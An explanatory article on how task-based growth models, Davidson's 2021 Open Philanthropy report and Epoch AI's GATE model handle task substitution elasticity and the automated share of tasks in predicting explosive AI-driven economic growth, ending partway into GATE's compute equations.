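# Task-substitution and automation assumptions in models of explosive economic growth from AI

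## What do the elasticity of substitution and the automated share do in a growth model?

Growth models describe how an economy turns labour, machines and technology into output, and how those inputs change from year to year. Many recent models of artificial intelligence (AI) and growth are task-based. They split production into a large number of tasks, such as welding a joint, reading an X-ray or drafting a contract, and let machines take over more of them as technology improves. Some researchers using these models get growth close to today's rate, while others get growth ten times as fast. Much of the difference comes from two assumptions, about how readily more of one task makes up for less of another and how fast the share of tasks that machines can do rises.

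Growth at the fast end of that range is called explosive. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product (the total output of the world economy) above 30% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two to three years, as Davidson noted in an accompanying post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Other researchers have kept the threshold, including Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The threshold is a convention, ten times the recent rate, and the mathematics below does not change at 30%.

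### Adding tasks up into output

A task is one piece of the work that goes into output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) assume for simplicity that one unit of labour produces one unit of any task that machines cannot yet do, and that one unit of capital (machines and other equipment) produces one unit of any task that machines can do. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines can do at a given time. It runs from 0, where people do everything, to 1, which is full automation.

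Next comes a rule for combining the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the standard one in its growth model *GATE* (2025):

$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here T_i is the amount of task i done, and T is the combined total. The integral is a sum over a very large number of very small tasks. The formula raises the quantity of each task to the power ρ, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ. If every task doubles, the total doubles. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula because one number, σ, describes how easily any task can substitute for any other.

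The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how strongly firms respond to changes in relative prices. If the price of one task rises by 1% relative to another, cost-minimising firms cut their relative use of it by about σ percent. The substitution parameter ρ expresses the same information and makes the algebra shorter, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, two-thirds to ρ = −0.5, and 1 to ρ = 0. It is worth converting ρ to σ every time because the ρ scale stretches out the low elasticities. For example, ρ = −5 and ρ = −0.2 look very far apart, but they correspond to elasticities of 0.17 and 0.83.

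Suppose workers and machines together supply half of all tasks in quantity 1 and the other half in quantity 100. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, total output is 1.98. If σ is 1, output is 10, and if σ is 2, it is about 30. So when σ is as low as 0.5, a hundredfold increase in half of the tasks does not quite double output.

Economists call tasks complements when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call complementary tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an everyday example. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

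### The output ceiling

Machines are an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can invest part of its output to have more of them next year, but workers are not, at least today, because richer countries do not respond to higher output by having more children. It therefore makes sense to ask what happens when machine work becomes unlimited and human work does not.

Start with an economy in which people do everything and spread their labour, L, evenly over all tasks. Let machines take over a share f of the tasks, and let the quantity of machine work grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and an enormous number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The automated tasks therefore drop out of the sum and only the human ones are left:

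$$T = \left((1-f)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = (1-f)^{1/\rho}\,L$$

The exponent 1/ρ is negative and 1 − f is between 0 and 1, so the total rises by a finite amount to the output ceiling. Adding more machines cannot raise the total past this ceiling unless f increases.

The calculation assumes that the workers whose tasks went to machines contribute nothing more. If they move instead to the tasks that remain, each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) units of labour, and the ceiling is higher:

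$$T = \left((1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = (1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}\,L$$

GATE lets users choose between these two cases. The default is full labour reallocation, which Epoch AI concedes could give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's impact. In the alternative setting, each worker has skills for only one task and leaves production when that task is automated. Epoch AI calls this setting extremely conservative. Workers' actual ability to retrain presumably lies somewhere between these two extremes, but the formulas do not determine where.

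*GATE* includes a worked example in which displaced workers do not move to other tasks. The example sets ρ = −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, and makes the labour input to a third of the tasks infinite. Total output then rises by a factor of (2/3)⁻², or 2.25. If the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, the exponent would be −3 and output would rise by a factor of about 3.4.

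In the full model, T is only the labour side of production, not total output. With the default settings, output depends on T raised to the power 0.65 and physical capital raised to the power 0.35. If the capital stock stayed the same, a 2.25-fold rise in T would raise output to about 1.7 times its old level. Output reaches 2.25 times its old level only after saving has increased the capital stock in the same proportion.

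The table applies both formulas to a range of cases. Each entry is the ceiling on T as a multiple of its level before automation, first without labour reallocation and then with it.

| Automated share (f) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 / 1.8 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 100 / 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 / 720 | 100 / 10,000 | 10,000 / 1,000,000 |

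At modest levels of automation, the ceiling on output is low whatever the elasticity, so economists can disagree about σ without disagreeing much about output. At 90% or 99% automation, the choice of σ changes the ceiling by factors of ten or more. So does the assumption about retraining, which tends to get far less attention.

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast output can grow before reaching it. At 30% a year, an economy quadruples in a little over five years and grows a hundredfold in under 18. With σ at 0.5, full reallocation and 90% of tasks automated, explosive growth could last more than 15 years before the ceiling stopped it. Complementarity between tasks therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth by itself, though it does prevent such growth from continuing forever if the automated share stays fixed.

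### Why one round of automation does not raise growth for good

Suppose f jumps from 0 to one-third and then stays there. Output climbs towards a new ceiling, quickly at first and then more slowly as each extra machine adds less. As output nears the ceiling, growth falls back to the rate set by other factors, such as population growth or better technology. The economy is permanently richer, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. Aghion and colleagues show that long-run growth is zero if tasks are complements, the automated share is constant and below 1, population is constant, and there is no other technical progress.

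Automation can keep adding to growth only if the ceiling keeps rising, which requires f to keep rising. In the simplest case, which Aghion and colleagues work out, machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining tasks each year. (They write θ for m and β for f.) If m is 5%, machines take over 5% of the human tasks this year and 5% of what is left next year. The automated share approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the human share, 1 − f, shrinks at rate m.

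The growth rate then follows from the ceiling formula with full reallocation. The ceiling is proportional to (1 − f) raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). A quantity that shrinks at rate m, raised to that power, grows at rate

$$\frac{m}{1-\sigma}$$

With m at 2% and σ at 0.5, automation contributes 4 percentage points of growth a year. As automation proceeds, a given number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so labour per remaining task rises exponentially, and those are the tasks that limit output. This is why Aghion and colleagues conclude, to their own surprise, that automating complementary tasks acts like an improvement in labour. Automation also spreads machines more thinly over more tasks, which by itself makes them less effective.

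The same pace of automation contributes more to growth when σ is higher, because each step of automation relieves a bottleneck by more. If continuing automation had to supply all of a 30% annual growth rate, or about 26% in the continuously compounded terms the formula uses, machines would have to take over about 18% of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.3, about 13% if σ is 0.5, and about 8% if σ is 0.7. Without labour reallocation, the contribution shrinks to σm/(1 − σ), so it halves at σ = 0.5.

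Assuming that a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year is convenient, but other paths give different results. If machines instead took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, that fraction would rise as fewer tasks remained. At σ = 0.5, the contribution to growth would be about 2 percentage points at the start, 4 when half the tasks were automated, and 20 at 90%. Growth can therefore accelerate sharply even if the number of tasks automated each year stays constant. A modeller who draws f as a straight line up to 1 is making a strong assumption about the final stage of automation.

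These results require capital to keep pace with automation. Aghion and colleagues note that automation raises output only if each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. If it has less, automating more tasks lowers output. They also note that for growth to reach m/(1 − σ), m must not be too large relative to the investment rate. If tasks are automated faster than saving can supply the machines, the shortage of machines keeps growth below m/(1 − σ).

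A back-of-envelope calculation suggests that this condition is demanding at 30% annual growth. For the capital stock to grow steadily at that rate, investment has to cover the growth and replace what wears out. With a saving rate of 27% and depreciation of 6%, the figures Epoch AI uses to estimate the world's capital stock, each dollar of capital would have to yield about 1.3 dollars of output a year. By the same rough estimate, it yields about 0.25 dollars today. Either machines would have to become several times more productive per dollar, or people would have to save far more of their income. Both might happen in a world with advanced AI, but a modeller has to assume or derive this.

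Jones and Tonetti derive the same m/(1 − σ) term in a richer model, for the case where workers are equally productive at every task that people still do. In interpreting the term, they caution that automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker did.

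### Three regimes

The ceilings described above apply when σ is below 1 and some tasks still need people. If either condition fails, the model behaves quite differently.

When σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, each task keeps a constant share of spending, and the formula reduces to capital raised to the power f times labour raised to the power 1 − f. Unlimited machine work then gives unlimited output, even when humans do half the tasks. But extra capital still has diminishing returns, so machines do not sustain growth unless technology improves. If technology improves at rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − f). With g at 1%, that is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks and 10% when they do 90%. In this case, a single round of automation raises the growth rate permanently, because a larger part of each year's extra output goes back into inputs that produce more output.

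When σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes and people are no longer essential. As machines multiply, output becomes roughly proportional to the number of machines, and accumulation can sustain growth without further automation if saving exceeds depreciation. Few modellers assume that σ between tasks is above 1. GATE restricts it to values below 1, as do Jones and Tonetti.

Most of the very high growth rates come from the remaining case, full automation. When f reaches 1, every task can be done by an input that the economy can accumulate. The tasks may be as complementary as before, with σ at 0.3 or lower, but that no longer limits growth, because the economy can build more machines for all of them in proportion. Aghion and colleagues show that output then equals A times K, where K is the capital stock and A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Growth from accumulation is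 the saving rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. If A also rises over time, the growth rate rises without limit.

Davidson makes the same argument from history. For most of the past 10,000 years labour was accumulable too, since more output fed more people, and growth sped up. When birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century, more output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that does human work would restore the feedback loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems. Epoch AI similarly describes its model as one that gradually turns labour into an accumulable input.

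Full automation removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee 30% growth. The rate still depends on how much the machines yield and how much people save, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, make an exception for the case where capital replicates slowly. Factors other than labour, usually land and natural resources, may also be in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek point out that if such a factor is a complement to everything else, it eventually brings the ceiling back.

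If the fixed factor enters in Cobb-Douglas form with a 5% share of income, the result is much milder. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. Technical progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20%, which is extraordinary by historical standards but still short of explosive. GATE can include such a factor, but its default share is zero.

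### Two elasticities that share a name

So far σ has meant the elasticity between tasks. Much of the empirical literature instead measures the elasticity between capital and labour in the whole economy, which describes how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The two are easy to confuse because Trammell and Korinek define ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the economy-wide elasticity, and Epoch AI uses ρ for the same conversion of the task elasticity.

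Jones and Tonetti explain how the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, relates to the elasticity between capital and labour. If the set of automated tasks is fixed, a task model reduces to an ordinary production function in capital and labour whose elasticity is exactly σ. Firms facing higher wages can then respond only by shifting towards goods that use more of the machine-made tasks. In practice they can also automate tasks that people used to do, which raises the economy-wide elasticity above σ. An estimate for capital and labour is therefore an upper bound on σ, so Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the low end of the estimates they cite.

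The gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which production combines equipment with labour in Cobb-Douglas form, and robots can do anything a worker can. While wages are low, nobody builds robots, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. Once capital is plentiful enough relative to workers, robots become worth building. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes at the margin, with an infinite elasticity. This change comes entirely from capital doing a wider range of work, since equipment and labour still combine exactly as before.

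A statement such as "AI will raise the elasticity of substitution" can thus describe only a rise in f. The difference also affects the choice of parameter values. Epoch AI derives GATE's default ρ from estimates for the aggregate economy but applies it to substitution between labour tasks, which the model separately combines with physical capital at an elasticity of 1. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the upper bound, that default probably overstates how substitutable tasks are, which makes the ceilings at any given automated share too high.

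## What did Open Philanthropy's 2021 report assume?

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year at about 80% by 2100. Davidson set out to check whether economics gives strong reasons to dismiss an estimate like that. This is a narrower job than forecasting growth, which helps explain why his 2021 report fixes neither the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, nor a dated path for the automated share, f. (He drew up a dated path only in 2023, in a separate model based on computing power.)

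Open Philanthropy's 2021 report takes a family of existing growth models, adds the assumption that AI lets capital replace workers to some degree, and works out what each model then needs for growth to keep speeding up. It calls growth super-exponential when the growth rate rises without limit. Such growth eventually passes 30% a year unless something outside the model stops it, so a condition for super-exponential growth is also a condition for explosive growth, though it doesn't determine when explosive growth would begin.

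Most of these models don't divide production into tasks. They treat capital and labour as two aggregate inputs, so their elasticity is the economy-wide one between capital and labour, which can be much higher than σ.

### When research feeds growth

The first model has an elasticity of exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. Davidson took it from Aghion and colleagues and added a fixed factor, W, such as land, to make it more conservative:

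$$Y = A^{\eta}K^{\alpha}L_Y^{\gamma}W^{1-\alpha-\gamma}, \qquad \dot A = A^{\phi}K^{\beta}L_A^{\lambda}W^{1-\beta-\lambda}$$

Y is output, A is technology and K is capital. L_Y and L_A are the people who produce goods and the people who do research. The exponents α and β are capital's shares in goods production and in research. The returns to research, φ, describe how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones, and η, which Davidson sets at 1, is the strength with which technology raises output. Growth is super-exponential if

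$$\frac{\eta\beta}{1-\alpha} > 1-\phi$$

The left side measures how much a 1% improvement in technology raises research input through a feedback loop. The improvement raises output by 1%, some of the extra output goes into new machines, and the machines raise output again. By the end of this loop, capital has risen by 1/(1 − α) percent, or 1.67% with a capital share of 0.4. Capital's share in research is also 0.4, so research input rises by 0.67%. The right side is the rise in research input needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. Davidson uses φ = −2, rounded from the −2.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 from US data. At that value, each 1% gain in technology requires 3% more research.

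So the loop contributes 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, far short of the 3 that the condition requires, and growth today depends on adding more human researchers. The condition would hold if capital's share rose above 0.75 in both goods and research, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. Philip Trammell later found an error in the published proof of this condition and supplied a corrected one.

Davidson thinks capital's share is unlikely to reach 75% within a couple of decades but could by the end of the century. The trend he cites gives little support for even the later date. Capital's share rose by 5% in 20 years, and if that means five percentage points, it would take about 140 years to go from 40% to 75% at the same pace. Something, presumably AI, would have to speed up the trend. In a Cobb-Douglas economy without land, capital's share equals the automated share, f, so f would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.75, which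 means machines would have to take over nearly 60% of the work that people still do.

The threshold also depends heavily on φ, falling to two-thirds if φ is −1 and to one-half if φ is 0. If φ is 0.5, the value Charles Jones chose in 2001 to fit ten thousand years of history, the threshold falls to one-third, and growth in this model would already be accelerating. Davidson takes the absence of any acceleration over the past 120 years as strong evidence against such high values today. He also notes that Bloom and colleagues counted only labour as an input to research, and that including capital might change their estimate somewhat.

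Davidson then lets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour differ from 1, separately in goods production and in research. The exponents α and β now describe the returns to capital and labour together, and he leaves about a tenth for land. The table gives his conditions, with φ = −2.

| Elasticity between capital and labour | Condition for super-exponential growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
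| 1 in both goods and research | β/(1 − α) above 3 | Fails, 0.67 against 3 |
| Below 1 in both | φ above 1 | Fails |
| Above 1 in goods only | Constant returns to capital and labour | Fails with land, holds without it |
| Above 1 in research only | β above 3 | Fails, 0.9 against 3 |
| Above 1 in both | β/(1 − α) above 3 | Holds, 9 against 3 |

(The report gives 0.9 as the sum of the two exponents in the last case, but the result of 9 needs each of them to be 0.9.)

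The 9 is well above the 3, but it depends on the fixed factor's share of income. If land took a fifth of income, the 9 would fall to 4, and at a quarter the condition would no longer hold. Davidson mentions a high-end estimate of one-third, which Kremer drew in 1993 from share-cropping contracts. That seems far too high for a modern economy, though no one knows how much a fully automated economy would spend on land, energy and minerals.

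These conditions depend only on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because they describe the long run, when capital vastly outweighs labour. Above 1, the combination of the two behaves like capital alone, and below 1 like labour alone. Davidson explains how imperfect substitution differs from perfect substitution by imagining a firm that replaces its workers one at a time. If the elasticity is infinite, every replacement takes the same amount of capital. If it is finite but above 1, the first worker might take one unit of capital to replace, the second two and the third three, but the firm can still replace everybody. If it is below 1, no amount of capital can replace all the workers.

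The timing, however, depends heavily on the exact elasticity. Starting from a capital share of 40%, capital per worker would have to grow about 180-fold for the share to reach 90% if the elasticity were 2, and almost 3 trillion-fold if it were 1.1. Both economies meet the same condition in the table, but only the one with an elasticity of 2 could plausibly come close to explosive growth by 2100. When only goods production has an elasticity above 1, growth also speeds up forever but extremely slowly, even without land. With φ at −2 and a fixed number of researchers, technology grows roughly with the cube root of time, so each doubling takes seven times as long as all the progress before it.

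Davidson's case for automated research does not depend on the average φ. Bloom and colleagues found φ = 0.8 for computer hardware, and Davidson derives 0.85 for machine-learning software from data by Besiroglu. These fields determine how much output an economy needs to produce more AI systems. In a small model, he shows that if φ is above zero in these fields, the number of AI systems can grow super-exponentially and drive progress in other technology, even where ideas are much harder to find. He presents this as a possibility, and it mainly shows that a low average φ cannot settle whether automating research would lead to explosive growth.

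### When technical progress comes from outside

Another group of models takes the pace of technical progress as given. If technology makes capital more productive at a rate g each year, the number of workers is constant and land is fixed, Davidson finds that long-run growth is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,g$$

where c is capital's share of income. Automation raises c, because machines take over part of labour's share. The fraction is the same one that appears in the Cobb-Douglas condition when the two capital shares are equal, but here it sets the growth rate directly.

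With a capital share of 0.4, a labour share of 0.5 and a land share of 0.1, growth starts at 0.67 times g. It rises to 1.9 times g if machines take over half of the tasks people do, 5.7 times at 90%, and 9 times at full automation, which is the figure Davidson reports. Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds almost three times as much growth as automating the first half.

If technical progress is 1% a year, growth at nine times that rate is 9%. Explosive growth of 30% would take technical progress of 3.3% a year. Davidson acknowledges that in this conservative model, full automation brings a large one-time increase in growth that may fall short of 30%.

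He also cites a much higher result from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson separates computers from other capital and assumes that their productivity doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. When computers take over all human labour, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. Doubling every two years means improving by about 41% a year, and the model assumes that computers keep improving at this rate after they become the workforce. Growth in this family of models scales with the pace of technical progress, so the 45% depends as much on the assumed doubling as on full automation.

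### Automating one task after another

Davidson weighs three answers to what level of AI would suffice for explosive growth. He puts limited weight on a tipping point in capital's share, because it disappears once the elasticity between capital and labour can differ from 1. He puts more weight on that elasticity being above 1, but objects that this approach treats every job as equally easy to replace. He puts the most weight on AI that automates tasks very quickly, in the task-based model of Aghion and colleagues. In that model, σ stays below 1 and explosive growth comes from rapid increases in f, the fraction of tasks automated.

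He gives no value for σ here beyond that bound. The formula m/(1 − σ) nevertheless lies behind what he writes about automation paths. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, say half, the automated share runs 0%, 50%, 75%, 87.5%, and growth gets a constant boost. If the fraction itself increases, growth can keep speeding up. Davidson's example is 0%, 50%, 80%, 95%, which he describes as automating a half, then two-thirds, then three-quarters of what is left. (Strictly, those fractions would give 50%, 83% and 96%.)

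The output ceiling rises very differently along the two paths, even though they look alike. With σ at 0.5 and full labour reallocation, each step of the constant path multiplies the ceiling by 4, while the steps of the accelerating path multiply it by 4, then about 6, then 16. With σ at 0.3, the multiples on the accelerating path are smaller, at about 2.7, 3.7 and 7.2, but they still increase. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on the path of f, and σ determines by how much.

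Davidson offers no evidence that automation will follow the accelerating path. He regards it as perhaps about as plausible as a constant fraction, which Aghion and colleagues favour. One drawback he lists for the task model is that it leaves out how tasks become automatable, and choosing between the paths would require an account of that process.

However fast machines take over tasks, growth cannot stay above sA − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is the yearly output of a unit of capital once machines do all the work, and δ is the depreciation rate. If A were about 0.25, roughly today's output per unit of capital, and depreciation were 6%, an economy that invested all its output would grow at about 19%. To sustain 30% growth, that economy would need an A of at least 0.36. Davidson therefore adds that rapid automation leads to explosive growth only if technology also makes capital more productive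 or the saving rate is high enough, and growth can keep accelerating only if A keeps rising.

If machines can never do some tasks, growth cannot rise forever, but Davidson argues that it could still boom for a while. In his example, human carers are the economy's last bottleneck. As long as care is a small part of spending, rapid growth in everything else means rapid growth in total output, and the boom ends once care dominates spending. The peak growth rate depends on how fast machines take over the other tasks, how fast capital accumulates, what fraction of tasks only humans can do, and how productive people initially are at those tasks.

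He does not put numbers on such a boom, but they can be derived from his definition. When he assigns probabilities, he counts growth as explosive only if it stays above 30% a year for more than ten years. Growing at 30% for ten years multiplies output by almost 14. The ceiling formulas then give the smallest automated share that would allow such a boom, starting from an economy in which people do everything.

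| σ | Automated share needed, with full labour reallocation | Without reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 93% |
| 0.67 | 58% | 73% |

These figures leave out other technical progress, which would lower them, and the slowing of growth near the ceiling, which would raise them. They support Davidson's claim that explosive growth doesn't strictly need full automation. The share of tasks that must be automated ranges from a little over half to practically all, depending on σ and on whether displaced workers can retrain. Davidson calls the model's seamless movement of workers its most striking unrealistic assumption, and expects friction to slow growth if automation stops short of 100%.

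Davidson gives several reasons why automation might not stop short of every task. People have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, so machines that match all of them would leave nothing to automate. Firms might also reorganise their work so that they no longer need the tasks machines can't do. Some customers will always want a human priest, athlete or carer, and if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the share of output spent on everything machines do would approach zero. Davidson doubts that states and other rivals would let the share they spend on weapons and natural resources fall that far. If they kept it constant, the economy would behave as if σ were 1, and automating a large enough share of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. The argument is reasonable for goods that bring power over others, but it is less clear that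 such spending would raise anyone's living standards, even if it counts as output.

### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, one of several economists Open Philanthropy asked to review the report, found growth of 30% a year very unlikely in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. (He wrote the task-based paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, and is not the Jones who wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.) His main reason is bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. As the price of what an economy does well falls, its share of total output falls too, and work that is hard to improve makes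 up more of the total.

The argument so far covers the case where σ and f are both below 1, which Davidson's report already allows for. But Jones adds an objection that would apply even at full automation. The models assume that once a machine can do a task, more machines will produce more of it. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone across town faster and might slow everyone down. A real improvement would require inventing a new way of travelling. Invention also takes time, because theories need experiments. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to choose between two theories would have to wait for people to build one.

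In terms of the task model, Jones questions A rather than σ or f. Davidson's report considers physical limits on how productive an essential task can become. He answers that with A at its maximum, growth could still run at sA − δ, which could be very fast. He also considers it significant that no essential task, among the huge number of tasks in the economy, seems to have hit such a limit yet. But he doesn't estimate the maximum, and his answer depends on it, since at an ordinary saving rate 30% growth needs capital to yield around 1.3 times its own value each year.

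In the exchange that followed, Davidson turned to services that copies of an AI system could provide without new infrastructure, such as medical advice, law, teaching, software and therapy. He argued that such expert work is scarce, so output could grow a great deal before its falling price mattered. Jones saw no reason for the price to fall later than the quantity rose. He reported a calculation using "the usual bottleneck parameter" in which income per person would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks.

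Davidson replied that a standard value of ρ was −½, which gives an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds, and that output would then rise fourfold. The report itself gives no explicit value for this elasticity. The fourfold figure is correct if displaced workers stay idle, but output would rise eightfold if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

Jones did not state his own value for σ. Without reallocation, the same formula gives a 50% rise when σ is about 0.37. With reallocation, no value of σ gives a rise that small, because moving everyone to the remaining half of the tasks at least doubles output even if σ is zero. A difference in σ may therefore explain much of the gap between 50% and fourfold, but Jones's figure is hard to reconcile with people being free to change jobs.

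The formula also helps with the dispute about delay. At σ = 0.67, a fourfold increase in the automated half of the work raises output by 78% and cuts that half's share of spending from 50% to 33%. A hundredfold increase raises output to 3.3 times its original level and cuts the share to 9%. Jones is therefore right that the price effect starts at once, and Davidson is right that output grows considerably while it operates. But a fourfold increase in output amounts to only about five years of 30% growth, and an eightfold increase to about eight, so neither would meet Davidson's ten-year definition. Meeting it would require the AI systems to move on to further tasks once the gains from the first half run out. Davidson suggested that they might develop robots for physical work or treatments that greatly extend life.

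Jones and Davidson ended up closer in their views than in their numbers. Jones considered a century of 30% growth practically the same as infinite growth, but thought a shorter period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Davidson agreed that longer periods of explosive growth are less plausible.

### Where the probability comes from

Davidson's main conclusion is that there is a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that such AI leads to explosive growth. He chose both figures as cautious lower bounds. His central estimate for explosive growth is about 30% in the report and about 25% in the accompanying post, and he says that on a different day he might give anything from 15% to 60%.

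For the central estimate, Davidson defines "sufficient" AI as a virtual worker, meaning one or more systems that can do anything a top human remote worker could do. He expects that a virtual worker would quickly lead to the necessary robots. The estimate requires a virtual worker by 2080, which leaves two decades for growth to build up, since an economy needs years to accumulate enough machines even when they can replace everyone. This allowance is the closest the report comes to a timeline, and Davidson considers it conservative.

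Davidson's estimate of about 45% for a virtual worker by 2080 is a weighted average of three probabilities. He gives a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's analysis of when enough computing power will be affordable, which he reads as implying 50%. He gives weights of 0.15 each to surveys of AI researchers (45%) and his own earlier study of historical precedents (15%). The weighted average is 44%.

He then supposes that each AI robot can replace one worker at lower cost. He gives an 80% chance that this would lead to explosive growth if no unexpected bottleneck appears. To get this figure, he starts with the 80% weight he gives to theories in which new ideas drive growth. He raises it to 90% because other models also predict explosive growth, then lowers it back to 80% in case all the models fail in such an unfamiliar economy. He also allows a 25% chance that an unexpected bottleneck prevents explosive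 growth, which reduces the probability to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying by 45% gives 27%. He adds a small allowance for routes that don't involve AI, such as emulations of human brains, and rounds the total of about 28% to 30%.

This calculation uses no elasticity estimate. If a robot can replace any worker, f equals 1, and the elasticity σ can take any value without stopping growth. The elasticity would matter if AI fell short of that, but Davidson assigns almost none of his probability of explosive growth to partial automation. He gives explosive growth a 2% chance if no virtual worker or equivalent arrives, and attributes even that mainly to causes other than AI. He grants that a lower level of AI might be enough, but does not estimate how likely that is.

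The 25% is therefore the only part of the estimate that accounts for bottlenecks, and Davidson says it rests on very little research. If a reader persuaded by Jones raised it to 75% and changed nothing else, the overall probability would fall from about 28% to about 10%.

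## What numbers does the GATE model use, and what growth do they produce?

Davidson's 2021 report left open how and when machines would come to do more tasks. In 2023 he tied automation to the computing power that developers use to train AI, and Epoch AI built GATE on the same idea. GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.61 and assumes that the automated share (f) rises from 10% to 100% as computing power grows. Most of the model's very fast growth comes from this rise in f.

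### Davidson's compute-based model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means firms would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of physical jobs such as plumbing.

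Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The unit is the effective FLOP, one arithmetic operation at the algorithmic efficiency of a base year. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, each operation counts as two effective ones. Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the difference in training compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess is four powers of ten, a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from about one to eight powers of ten plausible. He interpolates between the two levels, as he explains in a summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. If the interpolation is even on a logarithmic scale, his best guess implies that each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks.

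The time needed to cross the gap is its size divided by the speed of crossing it. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing takes eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years. When Davidson lets AI do part of the work in research and production, the time falls to about five years. Across many runs of the simulation with different parameter values, the median was about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

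According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's simulation combines inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution in goods and services production, hardware research and software research. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson had called a task elasticity of two-thirds standard. GATE's default is slightly lower.

GATE keeps the FLOP gap but applies it to all tasks, including physical ones. Instead of Davidson's rules for how spending grows, it has a planner who chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. No real economy has such a planner, and much of the disagreement about GATE's results is about what the planner is assumed to know.

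### From investment to effective compute

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, new chips, hardware research and software research. The last three increase effective compute, which is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year multiplied by software efficiency. Better software raises the effective compute of every existing chip, while better hardware designs improve only chips bought later.

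In *GATE*, hardware efficiency H, the number of operations a year that one dollar of chips can perform, grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta_H\,H^{-\phi_H}\,I_H^{\lambda_H}$$

multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a physical limit. I_H is research spending, and θ_H is a constant that makes the formula match current progress. Software efficiency follows the same rule with its own values. In both cases λ is 0.14, so a tenfold increase in research spending speeds up progress by only 38%.

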